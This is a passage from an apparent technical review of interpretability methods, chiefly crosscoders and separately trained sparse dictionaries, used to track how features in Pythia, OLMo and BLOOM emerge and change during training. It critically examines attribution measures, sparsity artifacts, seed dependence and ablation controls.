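Ge and colleagues then tested whether the features of Pythia-160M matter for grammar. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to choose "are" over "is" although the nearest noun is singular. For 1,000 such sentences, they measured the model's preference for the correct verb form and estimated how much each feature contributed at each checkpoint. They used integrated gradients with ten points and paired inputs, the same approach that Marks and colleagues took. (*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a parallel study, compares features across checkpoints by their relative indirect effect.)

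In order of emergence, the main contributors were:

| Feature | Fires on |
|---|---|
| 18341 | Plural nouns |
| 47045 | Plural nouns, especially subjects |
| 68813 | Compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk" |
| 50159 | The ends of such phrases |
| 69636 | The ends of such phrases, more accurately |

The last three each became the largest contributor in turn. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing parts of its mechanism during training. The order is plausible, since a model that recognises plural nouns can already handle "The teachers are", and only needs to recognise a phrase between the noun and the verb for longer sentences.

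Attribution scores are estimates, so Ge and colleagues also ran ablations. They ranked the features by average score over all checkpoints and removed the top 1, 4, 15 and so on up to 500. They also tried removing everything except the top features. Throughout training, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping only a few tens was enough to preserve it. From this and similar tests on other tasks, they conclude that the features are necessary and sufficient for these tasks.

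One of those tasks doesn't fit the conclusion. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top features made it much worse at this, but keeping only those features did not restore its performance. Ge and colleagues suggest that their method finds the features that distinguish the two names but misses others that the task needs.

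The plotted results also don't include randomly chosen features for comparison. For a fair control, these features should fire about as often as the candidates. Only about 50 to 65 of the 98,304 features in these crosscoders fire on a typical token, so removing features drawn at random from the full set would mostly remove ones that were inactive anyway.

### What a shared activation hides

Xu and colleagues' feature 20242 first fired on "firm" in every sense and later mainly on companies. A crosscoder would have trouble representing this change. Its activation threshold lets a feature fire on fewer texts at checkpoints where the feature's norm is small, but these are always the texts with the highest shared scores. The feature can't switch from "hold firm" to "design firm" between checkpoints. The crosscoder would have to use several features for the different periods, or one feature that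 fits each period imperfectly.

Ge and colleagues found concepts divided up in this way. Features 66688, 53542 and 42307 all fire on long passages with repeated text, but each exists for a single stretch of training, and the stretches don't overlap. When they searched crosscoders of different sizes for features with similar directions, they found three in the smallest dictionary and eight in the largest, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that fire often. They also think the features' firing patterns may differ slightly, in which case the division would reflect real refinement.

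The growth with dictionary size suggests that the division also depends on how many features the dictionary can hold. This makes it harder to interpret cases where one feature seems to take over from another. On an induction task, three of the ten leading contributors (50712, 53542 and 46091) are among the eight pieces of this one concept, so a handover between them could be the same ability under a new feature number. For agreement, features 50159 and 69636 both mark the ends of phrases and might be related in the same way. Repeating the analysis with a much smaller dictionary would help to show whether the handover is real.

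The number of weights in a crosscoder also grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, because each checkpoint needs its own encoder and decoder. The largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M has 2 × 32 × 98,304 × 768 weights, about 4.8 billion, or 30 times as many as the language model. Using all 154 public checkpoints would multiply that by almost five.

### Shared features that look unique to one model

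The most serious criticism of decoder norms comes from research on fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those shared by both models, those specific to Sonnet, and those specific to the base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and most of these were hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs.

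Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are products of the L1 penalty. They trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and measured

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 1 if the base norm is zero and 0.5 if the two norms are equal. They call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9. A feature that exists in both models can end up in this group for two reasons:

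- **Complete Shrinkage:** the feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base norm to zero. This is what happened to the component of length 0.4 in the example above.
- **Latent Decoupling:** other features take over the concept in the base model. Suppose a shared feature has an activation of 3 and a norm of 1 in both models, which costs 3 + 3 = 6. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature with the same activation also cost 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty gives no reason to keep the concept together.

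To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take the feature's direction in the chat model and find the scale β at which it best explains the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first scale by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Computing the ratio separately for the reconstruction and the error shows which of the two problems occurred. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the test.

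They fix this by dropping the penalty and using BatchTopK, a form of TopK that picks the largest contributions across a whole batch of inputs. Training then no longer penalizes norms directly, and splitting a concept between two features takes two places instead of one. With this change, most features with a high Δ passed the test.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added a set of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output probabilities were from those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, they ranked the 3,176 features with the highest Δ. The top half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, or even worse. Both halves went through the same intervention,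 so the bottom half serves much like a control.

Even with the repair, the crosscoder's reconstruction error over full responses carried slightly more of the difference between the models than all its features together. Because the two models share one activation per feature, Minder and colleagues could not tell a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that had started to fire on different texts.

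Ge and colleagues' penalty probably reduces the first problem more than the second. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, so the penalty pushes weak components toward zero with nearly full force and strong ones with less. The penalty also has one term for each feature at each checkpoint, so one feature that lasts for two periods adds as much to the penalty as two features that last for one period each. That may explain why larger dictionaries, which have more spare features, divided the repeated-text concept into more pieces.

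The scaling test would be less useful in pretraining. It checks for the same direction in both models, which is reasonable after fine-tuning because Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared features kept their directions. But a feature could be present at both early and late pretraining checkpoints and have a different direction in each, and the test would wrongly label it as new. Ge and colleagues' linear probes avoid this problem because each probe learns its own direction.

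### One dictionary for the output weights

*Learning to Read Out* (October 2026) applies the method to the unembedding matrix instead of activations. This matrix produces the token scores and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The crosscoder takes a token's rows from 32 checkpoints, so it needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary. It uses the same kind of threshold as Ge and colleagues, and a similar penalty.

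The paper also compares a shared dictionary with the alternatives on the same model, Pythia-160M:

| Dictionary | Features | Variance explained | Active features per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by 32 checkpoints | 8,192 | 78% | 204 |
| Shared by 32 checkpoints, larger | 24,576 | 92% | about 287 |
| One SAE per checkpoint | 8,192 each | 73% to 82% | 925 to 1,150 |
| SAE for the final checkpoint only | 8,192 | 79% on that checkpoint | 1,088 |

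The shared dictionary fitted about as well as separate SAEs of the same width, with roughly a fifth as many active features. Part of this advantage may come from the settings, since the shared dictionaries trained for three times as many passes over the data and nobody tuned the alternatives to match their sparsity. The main benefit of the shared dictionary is that each feature has the same number at every checkpoint. It doesn't save parameters, since it has 403 million, the same total as 32 separate SAEs with 12.6 million each.

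Explained variance can also be a poor guide to whether a dictionary preserves the model's behavior. Replacing the real output weights at the final checkpoint with the smaller shared dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 3.76 nats per token, compared with 0.23 nats for the main Pythia-1B dictionary.

*Learning to Read Out* combines six measures, including changes in decoder norms and the rotation of directions, and finds that the output weights reorganise most between steps 512 and 1,600. This window appeared with 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries of different sizes and settings, and the remaining one gave the next window. In measures that use no dictionary, the largest movement came slightly earlier, by step 512. These results make it more likely that the turn Ge and colleagues saw near step 1,000 reflects a real change in the model.

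The results on when individual features appear and decay were much less robust. In Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 features, about 46% of features appeared early and then decayed at a sparsity penalty of 0.3, but only 7% did at 1.8. The share that persisted throughout rose from under 1% to 83%. The choice of checkpoints also mattered. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features decayed early when the dictionary included the first checkpoints, but only 0.02% did when it started at step 256. The proportions of initialisation and emergent features in an activation crosscoder could also depend on these choices.

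*Learning to Read Out* also includes an agreement test with a control that Ge and colleagues' plots lack. It selects eight features on half of the sentences and tests them on the other half, using Pythia-1B activations from step 1,000 and a reconstruction of the final output weights. Accuracy was 90% with all features, 49% without the eight, and 94% with only the eight. In the control, removing random features with similar norms and firing rates left accuracy at 93%. This is strong evidence that the eight features determine the choice of verb in this test. But the test combines early activations with late weights, so it doesn't show how the model chose verbs at any actual checkpoint.

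The paper's main finding affects how one should date a model's abilities. In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could read the subject's grammatical number from the last residual stream vector almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. Ge and colleagues' attribution scores depend on that choice. A plural feature could therefore be present in layer 6 for some time before its score rises, because the output weights can't yet use it.

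To test whether the output weights set the timing, the researchers trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast these weights learned. Raising the weights' learning rate from a quarter of its normal value to normal, and then to four times normal, moved the features' median peak from step 128 to step 64 and then to step 32. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed also closed sooner, while the final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other. This experiment supports a causal claim because it changes training itself. However, each setting had only one run, and the output weights make up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

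## When agreement features start to matter in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

A feature can be present at a checkpoint before the model uses it, as the subject's grammatical number was in Pythia-6.9B. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut date features by their effect on a task as well as by their decoder norm. They study Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, and train each crosscoder on only two or three checkpoints, whereas Ge and colleagues used 32.

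The task is again subject-verb agreement. For Pythia and OLMo, the sentences come from BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. For example, the model should prefer "don" (the start of "don't") to "doesn" after "The granddaughters of every customer". The sentences for BLOOM are similar but cover several languages.

### Choosing checkpoints by jumps

Bayazit and colleagues look for checkpoints around which the model changes quickly. They plot task accuracy over training alongside the cosine similarity between the middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints.

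| Model | Layer | Checkpoints chosen, by tokens seen |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8 of 16 | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 8 of 16 | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 12 of 24 | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia's accuracy climbs from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stays level. The four Pythia checkpoints correspond to roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levels off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations keep changing until the end. BLOOM's accuracy jumps somewhere between 550 million and 6 billion tokens, but it has too few public checkpoints to narrow that range.

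This selection is sensible and requires little compute, but it leaves large gaps. Ge and colleagues found that most features start to form around step 1,000, which falls between Pythia's second and third checkpoints. The gap between the third and fourth covers almost 99% of training, so the analysis would miss any feature that appeared and disappeared within it. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

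Indirect effects at the 1-billion-token checkpoint (step 512) also need careful interpretation. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested Pythia-1B on pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb in both. At step 512, the model chose the singular verb whatever the subject, and got fewer than 2% of pairs right. An indirect effect at this checkpoint may therefore come from a feature that pushes towards the right verb even though the model can't yet do the task.

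Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and is trained on 400 million tokens, with an L1 penalty on each feature's contribution. Training takes about six hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints and twelve for a triplet. The crosscoder for the Pythia triplet has about 200 million weights, far fewer than Ge and colleagues' main crosscoders.

The triplet crosscoder describes the final checkpoint least well. Replacing the real activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of the difference arises because a barely trained model already has a high loss, which leaves less room for an increase. Still, some of what the final checkpoint does with agreement may lie in the reconstruction error, where it isn't attributed to any feature.

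### Where a feature is present and where it matters

The older measure, relative decoder norm (RelDec), gives the later checkpoint's share of a feature's decoder norms:

RelDecᵢ = ‖dᵢ,₂‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖)

A value near 0 means that the feature is mainly present at the first checkpoint, and a value near 1 that it is mainly present at the second. It covers every feature in the dictionary and says nothing about any task. Bayazit and colleagues apply the same formula to indirect effects and call the result the relative indirect effect (RelIE):

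RelIEᵢ = |IEᵢ,₂| / (|IEᵢ,₁| + |IEᵢ,₂|)

Their output measure m is the log probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. A positive indirect effect means that removing the feature raises m, so the feature was helping the model favor the right verb. They estimate the effects with integrated gradients.

With three checkpoints, each checkpoint's share is its indirect effect divided by the sum of all three. If a feature has indirect effects of 0.01, 0.34 and 0.15, they add up to 0.50, so the shares are 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. These are the published shares for Pythia's feature 10523, which fires on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". The feature matters most at 4 billion tokens, where its share is 0.68.

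The two measures are closely related. Marks and colleagues point out that the slope of m with respect to a feature's activation is the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient of m at that layer. For checkpoint t, with gradient gₜ, this gives

IEᵢ,ₜ ≈ −zᵢ · (dᵢ,ₜ · gₜ)

On a single token, the shared activation zᵢ cancels out of the ratio, leaving the decoder norm multiplied by how strongly the later layers respond to the feature's direction. Suppose the norm is 1 at both checkpoints, but the response is 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the second. RelDec is then 0.5 and RelIE is 0.9, because only the later layers' response has changed.

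RelIE also shares a problem with RelDec, because the formula makes the indirect effect zero whenever a decoder norm is zero. These crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can cause the shrinkage that Minder and colleagues described, so a RelIE of 0 or 1 is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What the ratio leaves out

RelIE discards the sign of each effect. A feature whose effect changes from +0.34 at one checkpoint to −0.34 at the next has switched from supporting the right verb to opposing it, but its RelIE is 0.5, the same as for a feature that helps equally at both. This matters in practice because the signed effects that Bayazit and colleagues plot for Pythia's leading features run from about −0.20 to 0.05. By their definition, the effects that are largest in magnitude work against the correct answer.

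The ratio also ignores the size of the effects, so two effects of 0.0001 give a ratio of 0.5, just as two effects of 0.34 do. The paper therefore sets averaged effects below 0.1 to zero, but it is unclear how this threshold fits the published results. Applying it at each checkpoint separately would change the shares in the example above to 0, 0.69 and 0.31 and remove most of the effects in the plot.

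Checkpoints also differ in how strongly they prefer one verb to the other, which complicates comparisons between them. Suppose a feature supplies 0.1 of a total preference of 0.5 early on, and 0.3 of a total of 3 later. Its contribution has fallen from 20% to 10% of the total, but its RelIE is 0.75, so it would appear to matter more at the later checkpoint. This is probably a minor issue between Pythia's last two checkpoints, since Yao and colleagues measured an average preference for the right verb of 3.21 at step 2,000 and 3.48 at the end. It is more likely to distort comparisons with the two earlier checkpoints.

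### Checking RelIE against ablations

Bayazit and colleagues list their reliance on gradients as a limitation, since an estimate doesn't guarantee a causal effect. In their defense, they cite Marks and colleagues, who found that gradient estimates correlate strongly with exact interventions, especially with integrated gradients. But Marks and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs on the finished Pythia-70M, a quite different setting from crosscoders on partly trained models with a billion parameters.

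Their own appendix gives a more direct answer. For each of four BLiMP subtasks and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they took the ten features with the largest estimated effects and ablated them one at a time. They divided the change at the later checkpoint by the change at the earlier one, and tested whether this ratio ranked the features in the same order as RelIE and RelDec did. The average rank correlations were:

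| Model | RelIE | RelDec |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.945 | 0.787 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.952 | 0.843 |

RelIE did better than RelDec in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The gap was largest for Pythia between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences like the one about the granddaughters, where RelIE scored 0.934 and RelDec 0.316. For OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens, RelDec was slightly better on average.

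This is good evidence that the gradients approximate real ablations for these features. RelIE's advantage over RelDec is less surprising, because RelIE estimates the quantity that the ablations measure. The check starts from features that already had high estimates, so it can't detect important features that the gradients missed. It uses absolute values, which leaves the signs untested, and it has no random control. Correlations between ratios also don't show how much the ablations changed the model's choice of verb.

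Estimates that need less compute may soon replace integrated gradients here. *RelP* (2025) treats each nonlinear step as fixed during the backward pass, so one backward pass is enough. On agreement circuits, the features it selected preserved the model's performance as well as those selected by integrated gradients with ten points.

The published feature lists allow another check. Bayazit and colleagues trained the pair and triplet crosscoders separately, so the features have different numbers in each, but some have nearly identical descriptions. One can take the triplet's shares for two checkpoints, rescale them to add up to 1, and compare the later checkpoint's share with the RelIE from the pair:

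| Fires on | Checkpoints | Pair | Triplet, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns ending in "-ans" | 1 and 4 billion | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 1 and 4 billion | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Singular nouns after "this" | 1 and 4 billion | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| "Woman" | 1 and 4 billion | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Prepositions | 4 and 286 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The agreement is close for most of them, so RelIE seems to depend little on which crosscoder found a feature when the feature is easy to recognise. Many other features have no obvious counterpart.

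### From word endings to prepositions

The main finding for Pythia is that features for particular words and endings lose influence, while features for grammatical categories gain it. These are some of the triplet's features, with their shares:

| Feature | Fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1067 | The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 4897 | Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
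| 11274 | Compound nouns | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 6746 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last two gained most of their influence after accuracy had levelled off. A preposition feature could plausibly help with agreement, because Marks and colleagues found features in the fully trained Pythia-70M that detect the start of a phrase or clause after the subject and help carry the subject's number to the verb.

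In the full list, nine of the leading features belong mainly to the final checkpoint, but only three of them fit the description of grammatical categories. Three others respond to names, two respond to line breaks, and one has no label. In the separate crosscoder for the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature that fires on regular and irregular plural nouns and promotes plural verbs has a RelIE of only 0.27. This means it matters mostly at the earlier checkpoint, even though it is hard to think of a more abstract feature for this task.

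OLMo also has exceptions. A feature for nouns formed from verbs has its whole effect at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of the three checkpoints compared, while three features for line breaks matter most at 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues note that OLMo may retain surface-level features more than Pythia does.

The researchers wrote the labels from the training texts that activate each feature most, without seeing the RelIE values, and acknowledge that this involves judgement. Keeping the values hidden reduces one source of bias. But they measured the features' effects using BLiMP sentences, which are short and contain no line breaks. If a feature labelled "newline detector" affects the model's choice of verb in these sentences, it must also activate on something other than newlines, and its label misses the behaviour that matters for the task.

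### Changes behind a stable accuracy

Yao and colleagues provide independent evidence that a model can keep reorganising after it has learned agreement. They studied neurons and attention heads, instead of crosscoder features, in Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M. They shortlisted neurons with the method from *RelP* and then intervened on them directly.

Mean ablation of a group of components tested whether the group was necessary, and replacing its activations with those from the sentence with the other subject tested whether it was sufficient. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the average preference for the right verb was 3.48. Mean-ablating 18 neurons and one attention head reduced it to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Replacing their activations with those from the other sentence moved the preference 83% of the way to its value for that sentence.

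Accuracy was already 99.0% at step 2,000 and ended at 94.8%. Over the same period, the main route for the subject's number moved from two heads in layer 15 to one in layer 13, which was the most important head by step 18,000. Such a change could alter the RelIE of a feature in layer 8 even if the feature itself did not change, because the heads that read it are in later layers.

The neurons were more stable than the features. At step 18,000, Yao and colleagues needed 21 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50% on both measures, and 18 of these were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. Of the 24 leading features in Pythia's triplet, 16 belong mainly to one checkpoint. Some of this turnover may be real, particularly between steps 2,000 and 8,000, which Yao and colleagues' overlap figures don't cover.

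The dictionary could also account for part of this pattern. OLMo's triplet has two features labeled "regular plural noun detector". Feature 675 has its entire effect at 4 billion tokens, and feature 10692 at 33 billion. Ge and colleagues similarly found a repeated-text concept split between features for different periods. OLMo may have replaced one plural feature with another, or the L1 penalty may have split a single feature in two.

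### Shared features across languages in BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues used BLOOM to test whether features for separate languages merge during training. The clearest support comes from the crosscoder for the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, with English and French sentences. Five of the six leading features specific to the earlier checkpoint fire mainly in one language, including one for the French "et". All five labeled features at the later checkpoint fire in several languages, including one for "who", "that" and their equivalents.

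They then ranked features separately for English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, and counted how many of the top ten each pair of languages shared. For agreement in number, the overlap among the four European languages was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others.

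The feature lists are a reason to interpret the late increase more cautiously. Nine of the leading features for French belong mainly to the final checkpoint, and all nine are also on the English list. Two of them fire on punctuation or brackets. The other seven have no label, and they could represent grammar in a way that people can't easily describe or have little to do with it. A feature for plural nouns in all six languages has 83% of its effect at 6 billion tokens and only 3% at the end. Some grammatical features were therefore shared across languages early in training and later lost influence.

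Bayazit and colleagues attribute the smaller overlap for Hindi partly to its grammar. Hindi verbs can agree with the subject or the object, depending on aspect, and many of the leading Hindi features respond to markers of aspect or possession. Most of the features Hindi shares with the other languages are punctuation features.

The paper also notes that Hindi makes up only about 2% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 15% for French. The crosscoder was trained on the same proportions, so its training data included about 8 million tokens of Hindi, which may be too few to learn the features that Hindi shares with other languages. Retraining it on equal amounts of each language would show how much of the gap comes from the crosscoder, though BLOOM itself would still have been trained on far less Hindi than French.

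## Separately trained dictionaries matched by when features fire

Researchers can also train a separate dictionary on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards. A match is then better evidence that the feature persisted in the model, because neither warm starting nor a shared encoder could have produced it. But two separately trained dictionaries differ even when the model stays the same.

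### How much depends on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose measured this difference on the finished Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP. The dictionaries were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%.

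With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no close match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was 87% accurate at predicting when it fired. The feature it was paired with in another dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on something else. If the two dictionaries had come from different checkpoints, a researcher might have concluded that the model had lost the feature.

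Some features depend on the seed much more than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Features that reappeared at least 95% of the time fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, while those that reappeared at most 5% of the time fired on 0.18%. The stable features also mattered more to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower firing rate. In Pythia-160M, the share of unstable features ranged from 5% to 47%, depending on the layer and dictionary size.

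The unstable features of different dictionaries covered much the same part of activation space. This suggests that the dictionaries often divide the same information in different ways, so when a feature has no match in another dictionary, other features there may still capture its information.

Too little training data makes the problem worse. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Pythia-160M, 1.7% of features met Paulo and Belrose's criterion after 5 million tokens and 14.9% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality often came close to the reference's much earlier. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited compute, reconstruction can seem to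 have converged while the directions from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

### Comparing dictionaries as a whole

Matching is unnecessary if the question is only what kinds of features each dictionary contains. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) took this approach with six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese-English model. They sorted all 32,768 features at each checkpoint by the language of the texts that activated them most, and manually sorted the first 100 by meaning.

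Early on, most features fired on a mixture of Japanese and English, apparently at random. Features for a single language became more common by the middle of training. Mixed features then increased again, but these fired on matching content in both languages. Features for single tokens became common before features for concepts. These trends don't show whether a Japanese feature gradually came to cover English or a new bilingual feature replaced it. The hand-sorted shares are also rough, since a share of 30% in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The published version, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, adds an intervention that inserts parts of the finished model's representations into a partly trained model. It concludes that the bilingual representations matter for performance.

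Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, instead trained one dictionary on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and ran it on 25 checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of its labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. They interpret the rise as growing knowledge, but *Learning to Read Out* found that a dictionary from the final checkpoint can fail badly on early ones. Exactly one of the dictionary's 512 features also fires on each exam question, so a low share of active concepts means that a few features fire on almost every question. This could happen because early activations point in directions that were absent from the dictionary's training data. The share also fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then rose by 56 over the next 10,000 steps, which is hard to explain as a loss and recovery of knowledge.

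### Matching features by correlated firing

Stecher and colleagues follow individual features in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through separately trained dictionaries. They train a TopK dictionary on each of four layers at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, for a total of 28 dictionaries per model.

They run all the dictionaries on the same 20,000 tokens and record how strongly each feature fires on each token. For feature u at one checkpoint and feature v at the next, the similarity is the Pearson correlation

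r(u, v) = Σ (uₛ − ū)(vₛ − v̄) / √(Σ (uₛ − ū)² · Σ (vₛ − v̄)²)

where uₛ and vₛ are the activations on token s, and ū and v̄ are their averages. The correlation is 1 if the two features rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, had already used correlated activations to match features between different models. Directions are of little use there, because each model has its own coordinates, and they are also a poor guide between distant checkpoints.

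An algorithm then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, so a feature doesn't always get its own best match. Suppose feature A correlates at 0.8 with C and 0.7 with D, while B correlates at 0.75 with C and 0.1 with D. Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 0.9. The algorithm instead pairs A with D and B with C, which gives 1.45.

Stecher and colleagues reject any pair with a correlation below 0.5, which is a fairly loose limit. Two features that each fire equally strongly on 200 of the 20,000 tokens pass if they have 101 of those tokens in common. The limit also applies only to neighbouring checkpoints. If features A, B and C come from three successive checkpoints, and B shares 101 tokens with each of the others, A and C may have only two tokens in common. For the features they focus on, Stecher and colleagues also compared the firing patterns at step 1,000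 directly with those at the end. The correlations were already high, so such drift is probably not a serious problem for those features.

### Births, deaths and persistent features

A matched feature counts as stable. An unmatched feature counts as a birth if it is newly active and a death if it has stopped being active. An unbroken chain of matches is a lineage.

The analysis covers only frequent features. To count as active, a feature must fire on at least 0.5% of the sample, or 100 tokens. In Pythia-160M, each dictionary has 49,152 features and uses 32 per token, so the average feature fires on only 0.065% of tokens. At the final checkpoint, 2,408 features across the four layers meet the threshold, about 1% of the total. The filter probably makes matching more reliable, since frequent features tend to reappear across seeds.

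The dictionaries were trained on only 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64), or 128,000 according to an appendix. The smallest sample that Ghosh and colleagues tested was 20 to 40 times larger. Firing patterns may be more reproducible than directions after so little training, but testing this would require training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint and matching them by the same rule. If only 60% of features matched, for example, many apparent births and deaths would come from differences between the dictionaries rather than changes in the model. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the runs found the same features.

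False births could distort the claim that features are born about 40 times less often per training step after the first 1,000 steps. The first two intervals between checkpoints are 1,000 and 9,000 steps long, and later ones are 23,000 to 40,000. If every comparison produced 900 false births, the rate would fall from 0.9 per step to 0.1 and then to 0.04 or less without any change in the model. A real slowdown is still likely, because Ge and colleagues also found the fastest change early in training, but these rates are a poor measure of its size.

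Stecher and colleagues call a feature a persistent carrier if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They find 51 such features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M, and argue that these form a scaffold for the rest of the model. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 were present by step 1,000, when the model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

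The selection rule favours early features. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present at only three of the six checkpoints, so it cannot qualify. Stecher and colleagues report that a stricter rule strengthens the pattern, with all 37 features that are stable at all six checkpoints present by step 1,000. But step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, so any feature stable at all six must be present by then.

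Persistence also can't be the only condition for selection. At step 1,000, 3,198 features were active, and of the quarter that fired most broadly, 43% had lineages that lasted to the end. This implies about 340 survivors, far more than the 51 chosen. The appendix describes the chosen features as "root-level", meaning that each one's firing pattern contains those of at least ten narrower features, so breadth probably accounts for the difference.

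### Removing the persistent features together

Removing one feature at a time showed no clear difference between broad and narrow features, so Stecher and colleagues removed whole groups across all four layers at once. Removing a group can reveal effects that single ablations miss because several features serve the same function.

They compared the persistent features with two control groups of about the same size. One contained equally broad features with shorter lineages, and the other contained narrow features matched by layer and firing rate. The costs are increases in cross-entropy over a model that already runs on the dictionaries' reconstructions:

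| Group removed | Pythia-160M, nats (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for the persistent and non-persistent groups overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because each condition used the same texts. An interval for the difference would be more informative. The published intervals alone are weak evidence that persistence matters in this model.

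Stecher and colleagues also say that removing the persistent features does about 91 times as much harm as removing the narrow ones. This ratio is meaningless because the measured harm from removing the narrow features is close to zero and slightly negative. If that harm were 0.12, the upper end of its interval, the ratio would be 7.5. In Pythia-410M, the ratio is 2.2.

The results for Pythia-410M are much more precise, and removing the persistent group clearly harms performance the most. But removing the narrow features harms it more than removing the broad, non-persistent ones, the reverse of the order in Pythia-160M. So narrow features don't provide the near-zero baseline that Stecher and colleagues wanted, and breadth alone doesn't make a group important.

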